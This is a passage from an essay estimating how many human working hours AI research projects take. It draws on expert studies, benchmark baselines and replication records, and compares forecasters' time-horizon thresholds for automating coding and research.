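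In a second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other experts carry out the ideas. Each expert chose a topic and received a random idea within it. 19 experts received an idea from a person, and 24 received one from the language model. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a paper of at least four pages. Si and colleagues paid them $20 an hour plus $600 on completion, and covered their computing costs.

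These experts spent 103 hours on average. Those with human ideas averaged 112.6 hours and those with AI ideas 93.7, a difference that Si and colleagues attribute to the small sample. Adding the 5.5 hours spent on a human idea to the 112.6 spent carrying it out gives the total of 118 hours, or about three working weeks. Because one person proposed the idea and another carried it out, the total includes some time spent understanding the proposal, which a researcher working on her own idea would not need.

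Coming up with the idea takes less than 5% of this total, partly because the experiment left out most of the work of finding a good question. Si and colleagues supplied seven topics and asked only for prompting methods, which improve a language model's answers by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. Twelve of the 49 writers already had their idea, so their hours don't include thinking of it. On average, the writers ranked their ideas at about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on before. Someone about to spend several months on a project would probably reject a middling idea and keep looking.

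The rules also removed much of the trial and error of ordinary research. Participants could change the details of their experiments but not the method. Researchers normally try another method when one fails, but these participants had to write up whatever they found. They made about three changes per project, some to save time. Six of the AI ideas called for people to rate the results, but the participants used automatic scoring instead. One reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the method worked.

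Another 58 experts scored the finished papers from 1 to 10, where 6 meant just good enough for a major AI conference. They judged the work as short papers, which need fewer experiments, but still gave an average of 4.0 to papers based on human ideas and 3.4 to those based on AI ideas. They often asked for comparisons with stronger methods or more analysis of why a method worked, both of which would have taken more time.

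Several participants continued their projects after the study. Si and colleagues cite three resulting papers, two of which appeared at an ICLR workshop. Nobody reports how much extra work the papers needed. This suggests to me that in an area where experiments are cheap to run, an expert can do most of the work for a workshop paper in 118 hours, but a much smaller share of the work for a main-track paper.

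The average also covers only people who finished. Of the 66 experts who started, 23 dropped out, one because the idea was too vague and the others for personal reasons. If people with slow projects were more likely to leave, the true average would be higher.

### Eight hours of engineering and 48 of replication

RE-Bench is a set of seven research engineering tasks from 2024. In one, participants predict the best balance between model size and training time for a given amount of computing, using only training runs that take at most a fiftieth of that amount. Such a study could form part of a real paper. In others, participants make a training script run faster or repair a model whose internal word representations have been scrambled.

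Kwa and colleagues, who reused the human results for their time horizons, report that the experts had eight hours per task and were told to get the highest score they could. The experts could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than unaided experts would have achieved.

The eight hours are a budget, so they don't measure how long the tasks take to finish. A script can nearly always be made a little faster, so the task of speeding one up has no clear end. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, and recorded every task as eight hours long. This is reasonable for comparing AI systems with people, but with a four-hour budget the same tasks would have counted as four hours long, with lower pass marks. The tasks also come with a scoring program, whereas a researcher has to decide what to measure and when the result is good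 enough to stop.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the experimental half of a whole project. Participants try to reproduce the results of 20 papers, all selected for talks or spotlights at ICML 2024, without seeing the original code. *PaperBench* divides each replication into between 94 and 2,551 small requirements, drawn up with help from the paper's own authors. Some requirements are for correct code, some for running it, and some for results that match the paper. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the participant meets.

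For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning and had passed a technical test. They collected three attempts at each of four papers, assigning participants the papers those participants felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time over four weeks, kept timesheets and could use AI assistants. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Three of these attempts reached 48 hours, and their average score at that point was 41.4%.

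A strong participant needed six working days to reproduce well under half of a paper, even though they already knew from the paper which method worked. The whole replication would take 116 hours at a constant rate, but the rate probably wasn't constant. Scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because participants were still reading, and matching the final numbers may be harder than writing the code. A perfect score is also a demanding target, since Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original code to reach it.

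The 48 hours include time when experiments ran overnight, so the participant worked for less than that. But the score comes from the best of three people, and an average participant would have been slower. Replication also leaves out discovering the method, discarding the versions that failed and writing up the results, so the original project probably took several times as long.

### Outsiders and insiders

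All these times depend on who does the work. In the second experiment by Si and colleagues, the experts were carrying out somebody else's idea and rated their familiarity with the topic at about 3 out of 5. METR's baseliners start with even less context. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseliner attempts and found that the baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection.

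Motivation also matters. METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task, but their time horizon, calculated the same way as an AI system's, was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded guessing quickly or giving up and starting another task. A doctoral student who needs a paper to graduate has much stronger reasons to persist.

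The best evidence on familiarity is still the finding by Kwa and colleagues that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix METR's own code. Only four software issues have times for both groups:

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Extra time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from a missing file | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 |
| Half of a two-part issue | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 64 |
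| Simple comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 |
| Reweighting a statistical calculation | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 |

The last ratio is probably too low because the contractor's solution needed changes before the maintainers could use it. The contractor in the second row also worked on a slightly different version of the issue.

If the same ratios applied to a research project that takes an insider three months, or 501 hours, an outsider would need 15 to 54 months. A project that takes an outsider three months would take an insider only 28 to 100 hours. If so, AI systems would need a time horizon of more than a year to handle an insider's three-month project.

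I doubt that the ratio stays so large for longer tasks. In the table, the extra time is nearly the same for every issue, between 64 and 93 minutes, even though one issue took the maintainer four times as long as the others. We would expect this if contractors spend about an hour learning how the code works and then work at roughly the maintainer's speed.

A second comparison by Kwa and colleagues gives a similar result. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. Contractors took 33 minutes on average to solve four problems in the shortest category, which Kwa and colleagues treat as about 4 minutes long. On two problems in the category of one to four hours, the contractors took a little over two hours, about 1.1 times the estimate. The gap between the contractors' times and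 the estimates seems to close on longer problems, though two problems are very few and the estimates are not measured times.

Learning a research field takes much longer than an hour. Kwa and colleagues cite a range of a few weeks to more than a year for how long new employees take to settle into a job. If an outsider needed one to three extra months to catch up with an insider, a three-month project would take four to six months, or 1.3 to 2 times as long. I find this range more plausible than 5 to 18 times, though it rests on a guess about how long catching up takes. Outsiders also become insiders during a long project, and even an insider has to learn the project's new code and data at the start.

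An AI system that begins a project without knowing its history is in much the same position as the contractor. When Kwa and colleagues ran three models on METR's software issues, the models' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Those models date from 2024 and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the result is little evidence of what AI can do now. But it supports measuring a task's length by the hours an outsider needs, as METR does, provided that we convert researchers' own estimates to outsiders' hours before comparing them.

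Skill affects completion times in the opposite direction from familiarity. A researcher at METR writes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. So the people AI would have to replace at a leading company may need fewer hours than a contractor or an average doctoral student.

### Few long tasks have measured times

Nearly all the measured times are for tasks of a day or less. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and METR needs to build much longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated times.

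Errors in METR's estimates of task length matter most for judging whether progress is speeding up. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so errors in a few long tasks barely change the trend since 2019. But recent models' horizons depend mainly on the long tasks. If METR's estimates for those are consistently too long, AI systems will seem to have improved faster in 2025 than they did, and the researcher at METR acknowledges this possibility.

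METR's collection had grown to about 230 tasks by March 2026, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) still described their lengths as a mix of observed and estimated times. The much longer tasks METR added later reportedly rely on estimates too. The longest timings of research work discussed here are therefore the ones Si and colleagues recorded, about a hundred hours per project, and these come from one type of research.

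Longer versions of the existing tasks would only partly fill the gap. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or limited resources. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, but they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. A three-month test project done alone would therefore be unlike most researchers' work.

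### What timing a whole project would cost

The cost depends mainly on the hourly rate and on how many people attempt each project. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour, which is very low for an expert, but participants could keep their projects and publish them. Kwa and colleagues use $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a mid-level engineer at Google, when they compare the cost of AI systems with that of people. Fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded on many of METR's longer tasks, so three successful attempts at a project might require six people. The table shows what this would cost in pay alone:

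| Length of project | One attempt at $20 an hour | One attempt at $143.61 an hour | Six attempts at $143.61 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | $3,300 | $24,000 | $144,000 |
| 3 months (501 hours) | $10,000 | $72,000 | $432,000 |
| 6 months (1,002 hours) | $20,000 | $144,000 | $863,000 |

Six attempts at each of 20 three-month projects would take some 60,000 hours of work, 24 times as much as all the human attempts behind METR's original time horizons. At the higher rate, this would cost about $8.6 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Timing people on METR's 26 unmeasured tasks would be far cheaper. Six attempts at each would cost about $180,000 if every task took eight hours, though some are longer and would cost more.

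Someone would also have to judge the results. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one replication attempt by hand, and preparing the list of requirements took several weeks per paper. Peer review is much quicker. Reviewers in the second experiment by Si and colleagues spent 52.5 minutes on each short paper, so four or five reviews took about four hours. But reviewers often disagree, and a review score gives less information about which parts of the work succeeded.

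Keeping people on the project could be harder than paying them. In the study by Si and colleagues, the experts who finished did about 100 hours of work within three months, and at that pace a 501-hour project would take more than a year. A third of the participants dropped out during those three months. If a third of those remaining left during every further 100 hours, only about one in eight would finish. Hiring people full-time would shorten the project and reduce dropout, but it would exclude most researchers who already have a job.

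A cheaper option would be to have researchers keep timesheets, as the participants in PaperBench did, on projects they are already doing. Their employers already pay for the work, so only collecting the records would cost money. The timesheets could include abandoned projects, and co-authors could record their hours separately. Each project would be attempted only once, so it would be hard to tell a difficult project from a slow researcher. But with a few hundred projects, we could estimate how long a typical main-track paper takes, and how much longer that is than a workshop paper, without relying on anyone's memory.

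## Why do some projects take weeks and others years?

A project's length depends mainly on how many attempts the researchers need before one works and how long each attempt takes. Someone comparing existing language models might need ten attempts of a few hours each, while someone inventing a way to train them might need fifty attempts of a few days each. Because the two numbers multiply, moderate differences in both can make one project take a few weeks and another a few years.

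### Kinds of project

Evaluations of existing models are usually the quickest projects, because the models are already trained and most experiments finish within hours. The prompting projects that Si and colleagues timed are also among the shorter ones, at about 118 hours each. Interpretability studies also use existing models and can start with a short sprint, but ruling out other explanations for a finding can take months.

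A new training method takes longer to develop because every test requires a training run. When a run fails, it is also unclear whether the fault lies in the idea, the code or the settings.

Datasets and benchmarks need less invention but a lot of labour. Each of PaperBench's 20 lists of requirements took several weeks to produce. If that means three weeks of full-time work, the lists alone took 2,400 hours, or 14 researcher-months. This kind of work is easy to divide, so a large team can finish it quickly.

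A theory project may need no data or computing, but the time it takes is the hardest to predict. The same researcher might prove one theorem in a week and spend a year stuck on the next. By contrast, a large pretraining project, which trains a general-purpose model from scratch, needs many people to prepare the data, keep thousands of chips running and test the result.

### Histories of individual projects

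Researchers rarely publish when they started a project, and even more rarely record their hours, so the researcher-months in the table are rough estimates from dates and team sizes. The table covers three papers, one replication and one project that never became a paper.

| Project | Start | End | People | Researcher-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention Is All You Need* | Early 2017 | Submitted spring 2017 | 8 | 12 to 35 |
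| Raff's study of 255 replications | First attempts in 2012 | Published 2019 | 1 | 12 to 61 |
| Raff's follow-up on replication times | 2019 | Released 2020 | 1 | 1 to 6 (a guess) |
| Rahtz's replication of one paper | About 2017 | Finished after 8 months | 1 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| Irpan's reinforcement learning idea | September 2016 | Missed its deadlines in November 2016 | 1 | 1.4 to 2.2 |

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. According to the Financial Times' *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, the collaboration formed in early 2017, when a Google veteran overheard two colleagues discussing the central idea in a hallway and joined them. Marche reports in the New Yorker that the team of eight then worked intensely for twelve weeks to meet the NeurIPS deadline. If they each worked 40 hours a week,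 they put in 3,840 hours, or 23 researcher-months, so the project took about three months but required roughly two years of labour. The total would be about 12 researcher-months if they averaged half-time on the project and 35 if they all worked 60-hour weeks.

The starting date is also debatable, since three of the researchers had already built prototypes that translated between English and German. A clear goal probably helped keep the project short. Aidan Gomez, an intern on the team, told TIME that the group was focused on building something very good at translation, and translation has standard tests.

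The choice of starting date matters even more for *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019). Edward Raff, a researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to implement the methods in 255 papers without looking at their authors' code, then analysed what the 162 successes had in common. Recording the features of each paper took about 20 minutes, or 85 hours in all, but the study depended on replications he had spent years attempting. If the average attempt took between one day and one week of work, the replications took 12 to 61 researcher-months in total.

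A reviewer of that paper prompted a second, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021), which added the time each replication took. Raff could reuse most of his data, but he writes that he "woefully underestimated" the work.

Six weeks of work does not guarantee a paper. Irpan spent that long on a project, or 240 to 360 hours at 40 to 60 hours a week, and did not produce one. Experienced researchers liked his proposal and he made progress every week, but he gave up on submitting to ICLR a week before the deadline. He then aimed for a NeurIPS workshop with a slightly later deadline, but his results were too weak for that as well.

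### Why similar projects differ

Even within one kind of project, some need far more attempts than others, partly because some are more novel. A researcher extending a familiar method can often guess what will work, but with a new method she has to test more possibilities and has fewer clues when one fails. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes spending a couple of months on failed training runs because of a mistake in how he had rescaled the rewards and image data. He at least knew that the original researchers had got the method to work, whereas they would have had to consider that the idea itself was wrong.

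Changing direction also adds attempts. A researcher who switches to a new method halfway through can keep her data and some of her code, but she has to repeat the experiments. The switch may still save time if the old method was never going to work.

Engineering affects how long each attempt takes. Rahtz spent four times as long getting his program to work on a supposedly simple test as he did writing the first version. With days left before the workshop deadline, Irpan found four quick changes that made his experiments run ten times faster, and realised he could have found them three weeks earlier.

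An experienced researcher recognises more of these problems early, much as the maintainers in METR's comparison fixed their own code faster than contractors could. Reusing earlier code also helps, because somebody has already found many of its faults. Rahtz advises against writing your own reinforcement learning algorithm when it is only one component of a larger system, because if the system fails, you won't know which part caused the failure.

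How much evidence a project needs depends on the venue. When Rahtz repeated a successful run with the same settings, only one of the three copies succeeded. A single success might be enough for a preliminary report, but a main-track reviewer could reasonably ask for several repetitions of every experiment. Some papers are also rejected and resubmitted, which adds another round of work.

### Work and waiting

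Waiting for a computer can make a project much longer without adding many working hours. Someone who spent two hours a day checking a 90-day training run would work 180 hours, just over one researcher-month. A large company would have several people watching, but they still wouldn't work for all 2,160 hours of the run.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates from 38 models that training runs for the largest models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. If the trend continued, the largest runs would reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

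Smaller projects also involve waiting. Irpan once had three days left to run two three-day experiments, the second of which depended on the first. Extra labour would not have made both fit, but faster code did.

Rahtz's replication took eight months instead of the three he had planned, partly because other things came up in his life. It was a side project, and at one or two hours a day, eight months comes to only 240 to 480 hours of work. Some of his training runs took ten hours. He found that he wasted days by launching a run to test each new guess, and got further by thinking for up to an hour first. Slow experiments can therefore add some work as well as waiting, because each one needs more planning.

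The distinction matters for automation because an AI system can write code much faster than a person but can't shorten a three-month training run by working faster. If a project consists of one month of work and three months of waiting, doing the work instantly shortens it from four months to three. The system could run other projects in the meantime if it had enough computing power. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would limit automated research.

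### How replication times are distributed

Raff's replications are useful evidence on how research times vary because he could date them from records instead of memory. He took the start dates from his reference-management software and the end dates from the public history of his code, which gave him times for 90 of the 162 papers he had reproduced. The median was 53.5 days, but the mean was about four times as long, at 218.8 days, because the distribution is right-skewed, with mostly fairly small values and a few very large ones.

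These times are in calendar days, and Raff did not work on each paper continuously. A paper he put aside for a year would appear to take a year longer, so the spread in working hours is probably narrower. But the 90 times leave out the 93 papers he never managed to reproduce. Some of these might have taken many years, and others might be impossible to reproduce.

Raff handled the failed replications with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method treats a failed replication as one that would take at least as long as the time already spent on it. He had no record of that time, so he assumed 218.8 days for every failure. Using the median instead gave similar results.

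The strongest influence he found was readability. At any given moment, he was 4.5 times as likely to finish replicating a paper with excellent readability as one at the model's baseline, and about a quarter as likely to finish one with low readability. However, he scored readability by how many times he had to read the paper before he had a complete implementation, with one reading counting as excellent and six or more as low. He would naturally reread a paper he had struggled with for months, so the score partly measures how long the replication took.

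He also found that theory papers took longer to reproduce than empirical ones, and that papers combining theory with practical detail took the least time. All of this comes from one person, who chose papers that interested him, so the pattern might differ for other researchers.

As with PaperBench, replication covers only part of a project. It leaves out choosing the question and discarding whatever failed, and it may never check whether the original researchers compared their method fairly with its rivals. Raff describes how Dacrema and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 papers on recommendation systems. They succeeded with seven, then beat six of those by tuning older methods more carefully. Rahtz felt that his replication had improved his engineering much more than his research, and he came to think that finding ideas that are both interesting and workable is the harder part.

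But replication can also take longer than the first implementation did, because the original researchers know details that their paper leaves out. Raff's data are therefore better evidence for the shape of the distribution than for how long a typical project takes.

### A worked example

If the factors that determine a project's length multiply together, project lengths should be skewed. Suppose a project normally takes three months, and that its novelty, the researcher's familiarity with the code and the speed of experiments can each double or halve that time. The project would take 24 months if all three doubled it, an increase of 21 months. If all three halved it, the project would take about a week and a half, a saving of less than three months.

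When many independent causes multiply in this way, the logarithm of the project's length tends towards a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the length itself tends towards a lognormal distribution. The fit can only be approximate, because real causes are not fully independent and researchers cut some projects short to meet conference deadlines.

The following example is illustrative and does not come from data. The median project takes 3 researcher-months, and 80% of projects take between 3 weeks (0.75 months) and 12 months. Both ends are a factor of four from the median, which fits a lognormal distribution. A tenth of projects lie above 12 months, and in a normal distribution the highest tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore:

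σ = ln(12/3) / 1.28 ≈ 1.08

The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median:

mean = 3 × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 5.4 researcher-months

To find the share of projects below a given length, we convert the length into standard deviations from the middle and look it up in a table of the normal distribution, written Φ:

share under one month = Φ(ln(1/3) / 1.08) ≈ 15%

share over six months = 1 − Φ(ln(6/3) / 1.08) ≈ 26%

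The assumed spread is narrower than the spread in Raff's data. A lognormal distribution with his median and mean would put 80% of replications between 6 days and 15 months, a factor of 8.6 on either side of the median. The assumed spread is wider than the CoDaS panel's guess of 5 to 90 days, as we would expect, because the panel considered only one kind of study.

### Short projects first

If project lengths vary this much, AI systems could automate short projects well before long ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI system can do every project up to a certain length and none above it. The table shows how much of the research in the example such a system could take over. The last column weights each project by its length, so a twelve-month project counts twelve times as much as a one-month project.

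| Longest project the AI system can do | Share of projects | Share of researchers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 2% |
| 3 months | 50% | 14% |
| 6 months | 74% | 33% |
| 12 months | 90% | 58% |
| 24 months | 97% | 80% |

If a forecaster sets the threshold for automating research at three months, a system that meets it could do half of all projects, but those projects take up only a seventh of researchers' time. Chan and colleagues are careful to say that tasks of several months are within the range of many AI research projects.

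The middle 80% of projects take between 3 weeks and 12 months. Going from the bottom of that range to the top is a sixteenfold increase, or four doublings of the time horizon. Chan and colleagues cite a doubling time of about seven months in METR's earlier data and about three months since 2024. At those rates, four doublings would take 12 to 28 months.

The real process would be even more gradual, because a time horizon is not a sharp limit. With the success curve described earlier and a β of 1, a system with a 50% horizon of three months would succeed at 75% of one-month projects and 20% of twelve-month projects. Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. A long benchmark project that consists of thousands of simple checks might be easier to automate than a short theory paper.

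Automating only the shortest projects would save little labour. If researchers handed every project of up to a month to AI and spent the time saved on longer projects, they could do only 2% more of that longer work. Handing over every project of up to three months would let them do 16% more, and up to six months about 50% more. AI progress would speed up by less than these figures if computing power or ideas, rather than labour, were the main constraint.

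The labour a project takes is a poor measure of its value, though. A two-week pilot that shows a year-long project won't work saves far more than two weeks of work. AI systems could also do many more short projects than people have, testing hundreds of ideas and leaving researchers to pursue the best. But the experiments would need computing power, and some questions can't be broken into short projects. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but they say we lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

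Short projects therefore seem likely to matter mainly by helping researchers choose their long ones. A laboratory could benefit from automating short projects well before its AI systems can do a typical project alone, but its researchers would still spend most of their time on work the systems can't finish.

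## Which project length do forecasters treat as decisive?

The project lengths that forecasters treat as decisive run from one month of human work to ten years. Much of this range arises because some forecasters count an excellent engineer's hours on real work, while others count a contractor's hours on test tasks. Nearly all these thresholds are for programming, which is only part of a research project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published several of them, now gives the most weight to a method that doesn't require a threshold length.

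### METR's one-month threshold

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one month (167 working hours) at a 50% success rate. They wanted to know when AI systems might produce large economic value or cause a catastrophe on their own, not when AI could write a conference paper. The month refers to how long software tasks would take METR's usual human baseliners.

Forecasters chose a month partly because new employees start to produce value at about that point. An AI system that can handle a month of work could learn a job much as a new employee does, then take on tasks that depend on inside knowledge. The threshold is therefore a sensible way to account for contractors being so much slower than maintainers. But the month is an average for ordinary companies. If a researcher needs one to three months to catch up with the insiders in a new field, the same argument would support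 a threshold of up to three months for research.

Their other reason comes from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who in 2023 proposed naming an AI system after the amount of time given to the human experts it can beat. As Kwa and colleagues describe the scheme, a one-month AGI (artificial general intelligence) outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for the same task. Ngo writes that such a system would necessarily outperform humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. These usually take people much longer than a month, so the argument seems to assume that a system that beats experts at every month-long piece of work could also combine such pieces into a longer project.

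Ngo's test compares the system with human experts, while METR's uses a fixed standard. Suppose a group of experts each have a month to write a paper, and a conference's main track accepts only one in ten of the results. A system whose papers were better than most of the experts' would pass Ngo's test even if the conference rejected nearly all its papers. By METR's method, it would fail the task most of the time. Ngo's test also covers every kind of intellectual work, whereas Kwa and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon on software tasks. They note that this is not a forecast of one-month AGI, though they think a system with that horizon might be quite general.

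They conclude only that they cannot rule out that a system able to do one-month tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society. This is a good reason to watch for a one-month horizon, but it is a much weaker claim than saying AI could then do research alone.

### Six months of real work, or ten years of test tasks

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the most detailed thresholds. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become superhuman coders in 2027. A company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would do the coding for AI research thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic adjust for speed and cost separately, so the time horizon they require only has to reflect the work's difficulty.

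Eli Lifland estimated the required task length at six months of real work, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He measured length by how long the best engineers would take with strong incentives to finish. He reasoned that a system that could do six-month tasks fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, and that less than a week was very unlikely to be enough. For the same milestone on an extended version of METR's tasks, timed with METR's baseliners, his estimate was ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years.

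Nikola Jurkovic required only 1.5 months on METR's scale, with an interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. The central figure is the geometric mean of the two ends:

√(16 × 4,000) ≈ 253 hours, or 1.5 researcher-months

He argued that METR's baseliners have a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI system might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached a month. He also expected a system with a one-month horizon to automate large parts of AI research with a little human help. Neither argument quite supports the threshold, because METR's payment scheme probably made the 90-minute figure too low, and a system that needs help with some of its work is not yet a superhuman coder.

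Lifland and Jurkovic both used an 80% success rate. They thought a system exactly as capable as people, with the same mix of strengths, would succeed somewhat less than half the time, partly because METR bases task lengths only on successful attempts. But the AI systems of 2025 had much more uneven skills. Giving one ten times as long might raise its success rate only from 40% to between 45% and 50%, so people would still have to do many of the tasks. That was a reason to require a rate of 90% or more. They settled on 80% because they expected a superhuman coder to be better at planning and correcting its mistakes, and because they could then use horizons that METR already reported.

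These thresholds are more demanding than they look beside METR's because they require a higher success rate. METR's 50% horizons are four to six times as long as its 80% horizons. If that ratio held for longer tasks, Jurkovic's 1.5 months at 80% would correspond to 6 to 9 months at 50%, several times METR's one month.

### Why test tasks need a longer horizon

Lifland's two figures describe the same ability, although one is 20 times the other. Part of the difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR's baseliners aren't the best engineers and start without context, so a job that takes a top engineer six months in her own code might count as a year on METR's scale.

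The rest comes from differences between the test tasks and real work. Lifland guesses that poor feedback is the most important difficulty the test tasks leave out. If an hour of test work is easier for an AI system than an hour of real work, the system will have a longer horizon on the tests than on real work, so a forecaster who extrapolates the test results has to set a higher threshold.

The tasks probably account for more of the gap than the people do. If outsiders took up to twice as long as insiders on a project of several months, and the best engineers were twice as fast as average ones, together these effects would explain a factor of up to four, leaving a factor of at least five for the tasks. Lifland also mentions that some of METR's scoring rules are stricter than an employer's would be, which has an effect in the other direction.

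Horizons also differ widely between kinds of programming. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), the 50% horizon on one class of easily checked programming tasks is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. If the 20-fold ratio and Lifland's both held, a system with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 20 months on easily checked programming and only about a day on real work. Both ratios are rough, and Lifland's was for much longer tasks, but a one-month threshold means little unless we know which tasks it refers to.

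### From three years to one, and then to no length

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) uses a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff but needn't be thirty times as fast as its best engineer. The model still extrapolates METR's time horizons to a required length. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed.

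His central estimate was three years at 80%. He cut it to one year in April 2026, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to how impressive he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same post says the automated coder milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

The change shows that the threshold depends on judgement. Kokotajlo saw that an existing model was more useful than he had expected and concluded that full automation of coding needed a shorter horizon. This inference is reasonable, but he made it without remeasuring any task or recalculating the difference between tests and real work.

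In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which it prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

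Kokotajlo's figures show how the uplift method works. He estimates that engineers are now twice as fast with AI as without it, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The part of the uplift above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months at his estimate of five months per doubling. The current uplift is very uncertain, however. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey, the geometric mean was 4.

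A reader commenting on the post objected that speeding up human programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. The objection has some force, because if AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go 20 times as fast, but a company would still need engineers for the last 5%. The group addresses this in its full model by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. An uplift of 20 therefore marks full automation only if the last few tasks are not much harder than the rest.

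### Automating coding is not automating research

None of these thresholds requires a system to decide what to investigate. Lifland and Jurkovic exclude generating ideas and setting priorities from the work of a superhuman coder. They expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research judgement as the median researcher at a leading company, but their definition doesn't require any.

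The AI Futures Project treats this judgement, which it calls research taste, as a separate skill. Research taste includes setting a direction, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The first milestone in the project's model is the automated coder. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. The model has no required task length for the second milestone. The timing of that milestone depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast it then improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research.

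Taste in choosing experiments matters because computing power is scarce. If a company can run ten large experiments a month and its AI can write the code for a thousand, faster coding no longer helps much, and progress depends on picking the right ten. The group's three forecasters estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. Kokotajlo admitted in December that relying on METR's horizons meant guessing how well a system with a given horizon would choose experiments.

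AI may already have some of this judgement. One of the forecasters cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. But the choice of a research question is harder to check, so these results could overstate how well the model would choose its own project.

OpenAI has named two goals that also go beyond coding. One is a research intern that can do tasks of a few days, and the other is an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI specifies a length of work only for the intern. An automated researcher in the ordinary sense would have to do the projects that human researchers do, and researchers mostly estimate that these take two to six months. That is at least ten times as long as the intern's tasks, and an intern can also rely on somebody else to choose the question.

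### Does longer work need new skills?

Some forecasters think the exact threshold hardly matters, because work that lasts a month, a year or a decade requires much the same skills. Lifland and Jurkovic make a version of this argument. For people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. A researcher who can keep a plan in mind, record what she has tried and abandon a dead end has most of the skills she needs for a longer project. If the same is true of AI, each doubling of the task length it can handle should be easier than the last, and a system that could do month-long work would soon be able to do year-long work.

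Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would become easier, and Jurkovic gave 40%. In that case, they assumed each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They noted that AI had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, so the comparison with people might not hold. Doublings might also stay equally hard if a system had to train on many tasks at each new length.

On the other view, longer projects bring new demands. The code is larger, the parts of the project depend on one another, and the goal may change halfway through. In a second forecasting model, Lifland and Jurkovic started with one-month coding tasks that had clear instructions and ready-made tests, then estimated how much more AI would have to improve to meet each additional demand. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the central estimates in months,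 assuming that AI improves at its 2024 rate.

| What AI has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do one-month coding tasks at 80% | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in much larger bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
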